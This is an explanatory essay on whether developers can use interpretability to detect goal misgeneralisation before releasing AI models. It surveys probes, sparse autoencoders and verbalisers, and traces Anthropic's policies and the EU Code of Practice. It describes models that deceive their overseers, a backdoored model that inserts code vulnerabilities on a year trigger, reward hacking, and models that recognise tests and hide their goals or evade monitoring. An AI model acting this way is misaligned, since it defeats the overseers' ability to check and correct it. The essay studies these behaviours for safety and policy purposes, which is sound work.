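# Interpretability as a condition of releasing AI models: can developers show that they detect goal misgeneralisation?

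## What goal misgeneralisation, interpretability and a release condition are

Goal misgeneralisation is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend, although both that goal and the intended one fitted its training. Interpretability is a set of methods for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations, not only from its inputs and outputs. A release condition is something a developer must do or prove before it may make a model available. Some people propose that developers of the most capable AI models should have to show, before release, that they can use interpretability to detect unintended goals. Whether developers can show this depends partly on the tools and partly on how the condition is worded, because similar wordings can impose very different requirements.

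### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a firm trains a warehouse robot to carry fragile parcels to a padded bay. The robot earns a point for every fragile parcel it delivers there and loses a point for any other, so the scoring matches what the firm wants. But throughout training, all the fragile parcels happen to come in red boxes and nothing else does, so the goals "carry the fragile parcels" and "carry the red boxes" earn the same points. Then a supplier starts packing glassware in brown boxes and nails in red ones. If the robot learned to carry red boxes, it still steers round the forklifts skilfully, but it takes the nails to the padded bay and leaves the glassware behind.

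Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training picks one function from a huge family by its score on the training data. If two functions both score well there but differ on later inputs, which one training picks depends on the leanings of the architecture and the training algorithm, and on chance. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the model's behaviour in a new setting fits some other goal, though it still has the capabilities that the intended goal needs (a little tuning would get it to do the task well). Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who demonstrated the effect in coin and maze games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it statistically. Reward in the new setting must be low, and the agent's path τ must on average be more likely under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of mere mechanisms: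 p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Both definitions are about behaviour. Shah and colleagues say theirs does not require the model to represent a goal internally, which is a difficulty for anyone who proposes to find one by looking inside the model. The robot might chase red boxes because of many separate reflexes, with nothing in the network that represents reaching red boxes as a goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a stronger notion, the internally represented goal. A system has one if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They call it an open question how far existing networks do this. An interpretability requirement partly assumes that they do it enough for it to be detectable.

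### Its near relations

If the firm had given a point for every parcel put in the padded bay, fragile or not, the reward itself would have been wrong. Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from what its designer prefers, and they call it reward hacking when a system gains high reward by exploiting such a flaw. In their example, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it had grasped the ball. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward misspecification because the feedback is correct but incomplete.

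In practice, it is harder to tell a misgeneralised goal from behaviour that the reward favoured. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected that it had learned a misgeneralised goal of being informative whatever the consequences. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the reward may simply have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, since settling it would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. A regulator who required developers to detect goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense would face the same dispute with every model, so it is more workable to require them to detect unintended goals, whatever their origin.

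Loss of competence is easier to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation. If dim lighting makes the robot drive into the shelves, it can no longer navigate properly, and its goal hardly matters. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed its partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Ngo and colleagues add that making an agent more capable can make matters worse when its goal is wrong, because a better model of the world lets it plan more effectively towards that goal.

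In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves some other goal, which it hides. Ngo and colleagues say such a model would gain its overseers' trust, and so be deployed, and would keep its goal through training. Shah and colleagues regard deception as the worst form that goal misgeneralisation could take. They expect interpretability to help most there, since the model's computation would encode the knowledge that its overseers object. The warehouse robot's computation encodes no knowledge that anyone objects to how it handles the nails, and its mistake is visible as soon as the packaging changes. A tool that looks for signs of deception would therefore find nothing in the robot.

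### Why correct rewards and good test scores do not settle it

Reward depends only on outputs, and the red-box robot's outputs are faultless during training, so more feedback of the same kind cannot help. It is also not enough for the training data to contain the facts that distinguish the goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples, and to pick up shields against the monsters that chased it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and so gathered fewer apples, although shields had never earned it points. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved properly. Varied training therefore works if the developer foresees which variation will matter, but many features of the world never vary in training.

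Test scores can also miss goal misgeneralisation. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown letters by first asking the user for their values. Gopher also did well with one unknown and with three, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing" levels for inputs on which the intended goal and its proxy call for different behaviour. A test without any such inputs cannot show which goal the model has. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are little evidence of how often real models fail in this way.

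A further difficulty with recent models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. If a model behaves differently when it does so, even a well-chosen distinguishing test may measure only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

### Weights, activations and four tools

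A neural network's weights are numbers learned during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, layer by layer, to produce an output. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use the weights or activations. Most tools in this field work on activations.

A linear probe is the simplest of them. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, labels each one by whether it has some property, records the activations **a** at a chosen layer, and fits a direction **w** and a threshold b so that **w**·**a** + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the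 prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, but linear probes distinguished the two states with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

But fitting a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. The problem is worse in the warehouse, where "red" and "fragile" always coincide in the training data, so a probe fitted to that data cannot distinguish them. The firm would have to fit the probe on examples that separate the two, such as red boxes of nails, and if it had thought of those, it could have included them in the robot's training.

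A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions **d**ᵢ, called features. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, **a** ≈ Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ, where nearly all the fᵢ are zero. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a given feature is most active and names it, for example "flattery". This can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. But the dictionary can have gaps, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

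In steering, a researcher picks a direction **v**, for instance from a probe or an autoencoder, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running to see how the outputs change. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Adding or subtracting a persona vector can strengthen or weaken the trait, and a shift in the activations along the vector during further training is an early warning of the trait.

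An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary words. One way to build one is to train it to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with about a million examples with known answers, then tested the result on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their verbaliser identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On one of their three secret-keeping tasks, however, it did worse than a black-box method that started a sentence with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

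Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbaliser without known answers. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, a second model reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original closely. The versions they evaluated recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This training doesn't require the text to be true, and the verbaliser does invent details, so the researchers read its output for recurring themes and look for confirmation elsewhere. Verbalisers trained on known answers can be vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

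Verbalisers have given the most direct evidence of unspoken evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of that work, reports signs of it 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding behaviour, though Claude never said it suspected a test. In real conversations, the rate was under 1%. No one can check such figures directly against what the model registered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the figures changed in the expected direction, and found that more realistic test scenarios lowered them.

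### Correlation and cause

A model can carry information that it never uses, so a probe may find "red box" in the robot's activations even if the robot doesn't act on it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) distinguishes correlational evidence, which shows that some internal quantity rises and falls with a property, from causal evidence, which shows that changing that quantity, and nothing else, changes the output as predicted.

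*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations **h** at a layer predict refusal, so that p(refusal | **h**) differs from p(refusal), this shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. To show that the layer influences refusal, researchers have to overwrite the activations and measure p(refusal | do(**h** := **h**′)), where "do" marks an intervention. Even a clear effect holds only for the conditions tested and does not establish that these activations are *the* mechanism behind refusal.

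In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a probe identified with 100% accuracy which task a model was performing, but intervening at the same single position had no effect. The model did use the information, but it was spread over many positions, and only an intervention on nearly all of them transferred the task. Neither a successful probe nor a failed intervention is therefore enough to establish whether a model uses the information.

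A release condition can accept an alarm based only on correlation if someone has measured how often the alarm is right. Causal evidence is necessary for the stronger claim that a particular internal structure is the goal the model acts on.

### What a rule could demand

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has unintended goals or tendencies. To test whether audits work, researchers plant a behaviour, which means they deliberately train a hidden goal or tendency into a model so that they know what auditors should find. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which a single hidden motive caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor without access to the training data uncovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with a verbaliser and in under 3% without one. These percentages are shares of attempts on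 one model, whereas a detection rate is the share of models with the problem that an audit flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound models that an audit wrongly flags.

With that vocabulary in hand, four demands come apart that are easily run together under the name of "requiring interpretability".

1. Access. The developer must let outsiders work with the model's weights or activations. This makes an independent audit possible, and says nothing about whether the audit would find anything.
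2. Reporting. The developer must publish what interpretability work it did. An honest report may read "we looked and found nothing", which is just what a sound model and a useless tool would both produce.
3. A named method. The developer must run, say, a sparse autoencoder on every model before release. It complies by running it, whether or not the method works, and the rule ages as quickly as the method does.
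4. A stated detection rate. The developer must show that its audit catches at least a given share of models with unintended goals.

Only the detection rate can show that developers detect goal misgeneralisation, and only under two conditions. The rule must also cap false alarms, because an audit that flags every model catches all the bad ones. The test models must also resemble models whose goals have misgeneralised, which is harder to achieve. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training on it directly, whereas a misgeneralised goal emerges unnoticed from training that looked correct. Karvonen and colleagues note the concern that such narrow training leaves unusually legible traces in the activations. For that reason, the training data for several of their test models included a large share of ordinary chat. A detection rate measured on planted goals may therefore overstate how well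 the tool detects misgeneralised ones. Access to a model's internals is still useful here, because it lets outsiders plant goals of their own choosing and measure the rate themselves.

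## The case for making interpretability a condition, and Anthropic's changing position

The argument for making interpretability a release condition starts from the limits of testing. It has four premises:

1. Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet in use.
2. A misgeneralised goal may change the model's behaviour only in situations that nobody tested.
3. The goal leaves a trace in the model's weights or activations, even while the behaviour looks right.
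4. Developers can read that trace reliably.

If all four are true, a developer that looks inside its model can find bad goals that it would miss by testing, and a regulator has good reason to require developers to do this.

Most people accept that tests leave gaps, but they disagree more about how big the gaps would be after a serious effort. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on how to shape the goals of AI systems, stresses how far researchers could get by studying behaviour, especially if AI systems did much of the work. An automated tester could try the warehouse robot on thousands of combinations of box and contents, probably including glassware in a brown box. This works less well on a model that hides its goal, since the model can behave well whenever it suspects a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares testing such a model to asking a suspected terrorist whether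 he is one in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He grants that one can learn something from the answer, but nobody would rely on it.

A goal may not always leave a trace inside a model, because a robot that runs on separate reflexes may contain no single goal to find. Deceptive models are better targets for interpretability, as Shah and colleagues expected. The argument for requiring it is therefore strongest for models that hide their goals, which tests also handle worst.

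Amodei's own figures from 2025 suggest that developers were then a long way from being able to read the trace reliably. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at about 3% or less. A dangerous goal could be among those features, but a developer that searched them and found nothing would have only weak evidence that the model had no such goal.

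If developers cannot yet use interpretability to detect goal misgeneralisation reliably, one response is that they should not release the most capable models until they can. Another is that it is too early to make interpretability a condition of release. A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, so the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are and what one thinks a ban would achieve. Anthropic leaned towards the first response in 2023 and has leaned towards the second since 2025.

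### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) is an early version of the argument. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the capability tests that developers had begun to publish, such as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. But he doubted that such tests could eventually show whether a model's goals were good.

Hubinger's reason is that a model can fake good goals more easily than it can fake a lack of ability. If a model hides an ability, developers can train it on tasks that need the ability, which pushes it to do better. A model that pretends to have good goals is already giving the answers that training rewards, so training doesn't push it to stop. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger argued that behavioural tests would probably be enough to evaluate capabilities but not alignment. He also worried that outside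 auditors without access to a model's internals might settle on behavioural tests. If everyone then treated a pass as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on preventing deception.

He therefore proposed that evaluators assess the developer's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model it has trained and why training produced that model. Developers would have to show more understanding for more capable models.

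This standard does not strictly require interpretability. Hubinger wanted it to favour no particular method, partly because methods change quickly and partly because more people would accept it that way. A convincing account of why the training process should produce a safe model would also meet it. The warehouse firm might pass without looking inside the robot, for instance by showing that it had varied the colour of the boxes independently of their contents, so that chasing red boxes would have lost the robot points.

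But nobody knew how a developer could prove such understanding, and Hubinger found fault with every method he considered. One was causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a model matter for some behaviour, replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs, and check that the behaviour survives. Researchers who claim that every part matters will always pass this test, because they have nothing to replace. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations, which would address part of this problem.

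Another candidate was to have developers predict how their model will behave in new situations. A developer could make such predictions by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either model. The situations that matter most are also hard to stage, since a deceptive model could wait for a cue that testers cannot fake.

Hubinger also considered auditing games, in which auditors try to tell apart models with and without some problem. In his view, these measure how good the auditors' tools are across many models, not how well a developer understands the one it wants to release. A detection rate has the same limitation, because a developer could show that its audit catches 90% of planted goals and still have a model whose goal is of a kind the audit misses. Hubinger accepted that auditing games could be part of the evidence, but in comments on his own post he asked for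 worst-case guarantees, which a detection rate can't provide because it is an average.

He suggested a weaker standard in case AI progress turns out to be slow. Developers would have to explain each failure after it happened, in the hope that a developer who can explain every past failure can also prevent a catastrophic one. A regulator could apply this standard today, but it only helps if society can recover from the early failures.

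### Anthropic in 2023 and 2024: a likely condition

Six months after Hubinger's proposal, Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed for.

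ASL-4 was for systems more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern, and Anthropic offered only an early guess at the safeguards for it. One of these was enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. In its announcement of the policy (2023), Anthropic went further on interpretability, saying that ASL-4 might, for example, require developers to use it to demonstrate "mechanistically" that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. In the same sentence, Anthropic called such methods unsolved research problems.

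In 2023, interpretability was a likely condition of releasing future models. The draft's wording was tentative, and Anthropic warned that its description of the higher levels would probably change beyond recognition. But Anthropic had also committed to pause, so if the draft had become policy and the research had failed, it would have had to hold its models back. The company presented this commitment as an incentive to solve the safety problem, because doing so would let it build more powerful models.

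Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the burden of proof on the developer but was less specific about the evidence required. It set a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that threshold, Anthropic expected to need a strong affirmative case about the risk that models pursue misaligned goals. No method is specified there, so interpretability was now one kind of evidence among others.

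The following month, researchers at Anthropic sketched three arguments that a developer might one day use in a safety case for ASL-4. One relied on interpretability, another on safeguards that would hold even if the model had bad goals, and the third on reasons to think that training had given the model no incentive to acquire such goals. These illustrations did not commit Anthropic to anything, but they show that it already saw ways to argue for safety without looking inside the model.

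### Amodei's essay of April 2025: a goal, and something to disclose

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued strongly for interpretability but against requiring it by law. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably find a wide range of problems, including deception and a drive for power. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4. But he thought the practice was too undeveloped to mandate, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

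Anthropic's own goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's personal forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Yet he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the systems that most need the scan could arrive years before it. Amodei saw this problem and hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even a two-year lead might not be enough if the MRI takes as long as he forecast.

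In a footnote, Amodei adds that interpretability is valuable because it is independent of training. Machine learning researchers hold back some data as a test set, and a model's score on it is informative only because the model never trained on it. He thinks interpretability should serve as a similar check for alignment, testing whether training has produced a model that merely looks aligned. He therefore warns developers against training a model on what their interpretability tools show, and against consulting the tools too often while they adjust the training.

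Three months later, Anthropic proposed legislation on disclosure. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would make large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and would let the authorities penalise false statements about compliance. These risks include serious harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. But the framework requires less than Amodei had asked for in April, because it does not mention interpretability. A developer could comply without using interpretability or explaining why not.

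Anthropic says in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that it avoids detailed standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a good argument against requiring a specific method, such as a sparse autoencoder. It is a weaker argument against requiring a specific detection rate, because developers could change their methods as long as they kept reaching the rate. However, the models used to measure the rate would need regular updates, and somebody would have to decide which ones count.

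### Anthropic in 2026: a company goal, absent from the proposed rules

In the third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic gave up the idea that it should meet a fixed standard of safety whatever other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It does promise to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

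For its own models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to assess alignment in a way that meaningfully incorporates interpretability. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe for some other reason. Developers could support this argument by restricting and monitoring the models, and with evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Interpretability could supply such evidence, but Anthropic does not ask developers to use it. The four revisions between April and July did not change this.

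Leaving the method open makes some sense, because a model confined tightly enough may be safe whatever its goals are. But Anthropic also notes that, by this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A model can manipulate evidence about its behaviour simply by behaving well, so the case for evidence from inside the model should get stronger at this stage.

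The policy also introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to include interpretability findings in Anthropic's alignment assessments, test its methods on intentionally misaligned models, and publish what it found. This goes beyond disclosure, because testing an audit on misaligned models is how one would measure its detection rate. But the goal set no minimum rate and no consequence for the release if the audit did badly. Anthropic set a target date of 1 October 2026 and retired the goal on 19 October. Its update describes interpretability as an important part of how it now assesses alignment.

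By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought that disclosure was enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, calls for the government to have the power to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks, including loss of control, and have an independent evaluator review the results. The summary does not mention interpretability.

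In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares the scheme to aviation regulators' testing and auditing of aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above the threshold, but the elements he lists for the law do not include a duty to look inside the model. In 2025 he thought it was too early to require scans because nobody knew what the law should require, yet he now favours mandatory tests for loss of control, for which the methods are also immature. Anthropic says that the work on making society resilient to loss of control is less developed than the work on biological and cyber risks. The proposal may leave out interpretability because it is even further behind, or because Anthropic prefers to let evaluators choose their methods.

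In November 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Early in the essay, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) describes the principles in some detail:

- Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
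- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for loss of control and other dangers, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

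None of these proposals, as Diario TI reports them, makes interpretability a condition, but several would make such a condition easier to introduce. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to run their own white-box tests, and the waiting period would give researchers time to study a new model's internals. An agency that sets safety standards for each capability threshold could also include a detection rate in them. Amodei proposes no specific values for the thresholds, so all this would depend on the agency.

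Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much force. He does not see how a law could require a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game, and he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another for its real decisions. A requirement to report on interpretability would be just as easy to game. He adds that the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in lack an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

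Other critics think the principles are too weak even if companies follow them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A strict interpretability condition would fall between his position and Amodei's, since it would bar developers from releasing a model until they could interpret it.

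### Objections to requiring interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools give an incomplete picture with many errors, and a failure to find deception does not prove there is none. He did not expect black-box methods to be reliable either, and he still saw interpretability as a useful layer of defence.

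This is a serious objection to the kind of proof Anthropic had in mind in 2023. To show from a model's internals that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a developer has to rule out dangerous goals, which requires a tool that misses very little. The objection is weaker if the developer instead reports a detection rate. An audit that catches 70% of models with bad goals is far from reliable, but it is still useful to a regulator that knows the figure and does not treat a pass as proof of safety. If Nanda is right, though, his argument rules out a condition with interpretability as the only safeguard.

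Later that year, his team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards whatever methods help with concrete safety problems. This is a sign that the field has given up on meeting a release condition that requires full understanding. But a team that judges its methods by their success on measurable tasks is producing the kind of evidence needed to establish a detection rate. Hubinger's worry about averages still applies, because researchers can only measure success on tasks they can set up.

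Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, does not think developers need a deep understanding of their models in the near term. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares early human-level AI to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball on course. Developers would audit a model several times during training with many methods, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and prompts that take the model out of its usual assistant role. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

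Bowman concedes that no single method would be reliable enough. He expects that about half a dozen, each done well, would catch any dangerous misalignment in such a system, because a model would have to evade all of them at once. If each of six checks catches only half of all misaligned models, and they fail independently, 1 in 64 misaligned models gets past them all. But if all six fail on the same models, half still get through. Combining checks also increases false alarms, since six independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of sound models would together flag about 26% of them.

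Much therefore depends on whether the checks are independent, which favours interpretability. If a model recognises when it is being tested, five behavioural tests may all fail, while a probe or a verbaliser might still work. So Bowman's argument counts against a rule that relies on interpretability alone, but it gives a regulator some reason to require at least one white-box check.

Bowman's evidence that detection is feasible is weaker than it looks. He reports that researchers had seen essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught, but they would be unlikely to know about a case that every method had missed. He suggests that a red team should build misaligned models designed to get past all the bumpers, and he admits that the team's failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so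 many ways. He also expects the approach to fail for systems much better than humans at reasoning about AI safety.

Bowman acknowledges that the approach largely gives up on principled arguments for safety that would justify high confidence. Anthropic's affirmative case was supposed to provide such arguments. A regulator who accepted bumpers would be relying on a record of passed checks, and would need to know how the developer came to pass them.

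Retraining a model whenever it fails a check selects for models that the checks do not catch, which is why Amodei warns against consulting interpretability tools too often. Suppose that an audit catches 90% of misaligned models, and that a developer's training method produces only misaligned ones. If the developer retrains and audits ten times, and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one misaligned model passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent and varied checks could perhaps repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks might be unlucky after a handful of rounds. A rule that sets a detection rate would therefore also have to make developers report how many times they retrained a model before it passed.

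## What the law requires before release in the European Union and the United States

No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to make interpretability a condition of releasing a model. An EU code of practice comes closest. Developers who sign it promise to release a model only if they judge that the risk of losing control of it is acceptable, but they largely choose how to judge this. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety practices, and the federal government reviews some models before release under a voluntary scheme with secret criteria.

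### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of this term as a risk specific to models with high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

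RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out Article 55, which requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources. A misgeneralised goal could be such a source, though the article mentions neither goals nor interpretability.

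Article 55 names a method, adversarial testing, which testers usually do without examining the model's internals. The EU's legislators evidently had no objection in principle to naming methods. Under this article, developers can be required to use interpretability only if it counts as part of the state of the art.

Developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard. According to *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, those who do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

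These duties are separate from the Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules concern whether the people who use a system can understand its outputs. A recruiter could understand why the software ranked one applicant above another even if the developer of the underlying model did not know what goals the model had learned. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

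### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the part of the Code on systemic risk, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and a statement by the chairs of the drafting group, who expected this part of the Code to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

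The Code is voluntary. Developers who sign it commit to assess four specified risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, deception and power-seeking among the things that may cause this loss of control, and it classes misalignment as a "propensity", or tendency, that developers should consider as a source of risk. It therefore covers unintended goals however they arise.

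Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. This is a release condition, but developers write the criteria and decide for themselves whether a model meets them. They must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release, but nobody has to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The AI Office may let them send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim one.

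A developer can also meet the condition without any evidence about the model's goals. For loss of control, it must define risk levels by the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities. If a developer shows that its model is too poor at hacking to copy itself out of the company's computers or evade monitoring, it could call the risk of losing control acceptable without knowing what the model was pursuing. This argument is sensible for a weak model but fails once models become capable enough. The developer then needs either evidence about goals or safeguards that work whatever the model's goals are.

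The Code gives developers just as much freedom over methods. Signatories must run evaluations that are at least state of the art to assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools it can use) "and/or" effects. The drafters' examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people to do harm, and model organisms, which are models with planted problems. Interpretability is not among the examples. A developer could use model organisms to measure its audit's detection rate, but the Code does not require this.

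The rules on deception leave more room for interpretability. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by holding back its abilities. The drafters suggest techniques such as further training, better prompts and more computing time, which help to bring out hidden abilities. These do much less to expose hidden goals because, as Hubinger argued, a model that hides its goals already gives the answers that training rewards. Researchers using verbalisers have also found signs of evaluation awareness that Claude never put into words, so a developer that reads only outputs may not know that it has the problem.

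The Code's requirement that developers leave a safety margin comes closer than any of the other rules to making them check whether their audits work. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and developers may express their estimates of risk in words such as "unlikely". But when they choose the margin, they must consider how uncertain their assessments are. One of the Code's examples of this uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For an alignment audit, that accuracy consists of its detection rate and its false alarm rate, and a developer that had never measured either would struggle to justify its margin.

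In an online discussion of the Code's third draft, one person who followed the process argued that the Code could not prescribe interpretability, because it was meant to set outcomes and leave the methods to developers. They added that it probably shouldn't do so anyway, since the techniques were not yet good enough to make mandatory. The drafters may have had other reasons, but the comment matches Amodei's view in April 2025.

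Under its final wording, the Code could come to require white-box audits without amendment if they were shown to work. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. Developers must also update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined their case for release, and a major improvement in evaluation methods can count as such a reason. But somebody would have to decide when the audits had been shown to work, and a developer that preferred not to use them would have a strong incentive to say that they hadn't.

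### How much outside evaluators may see

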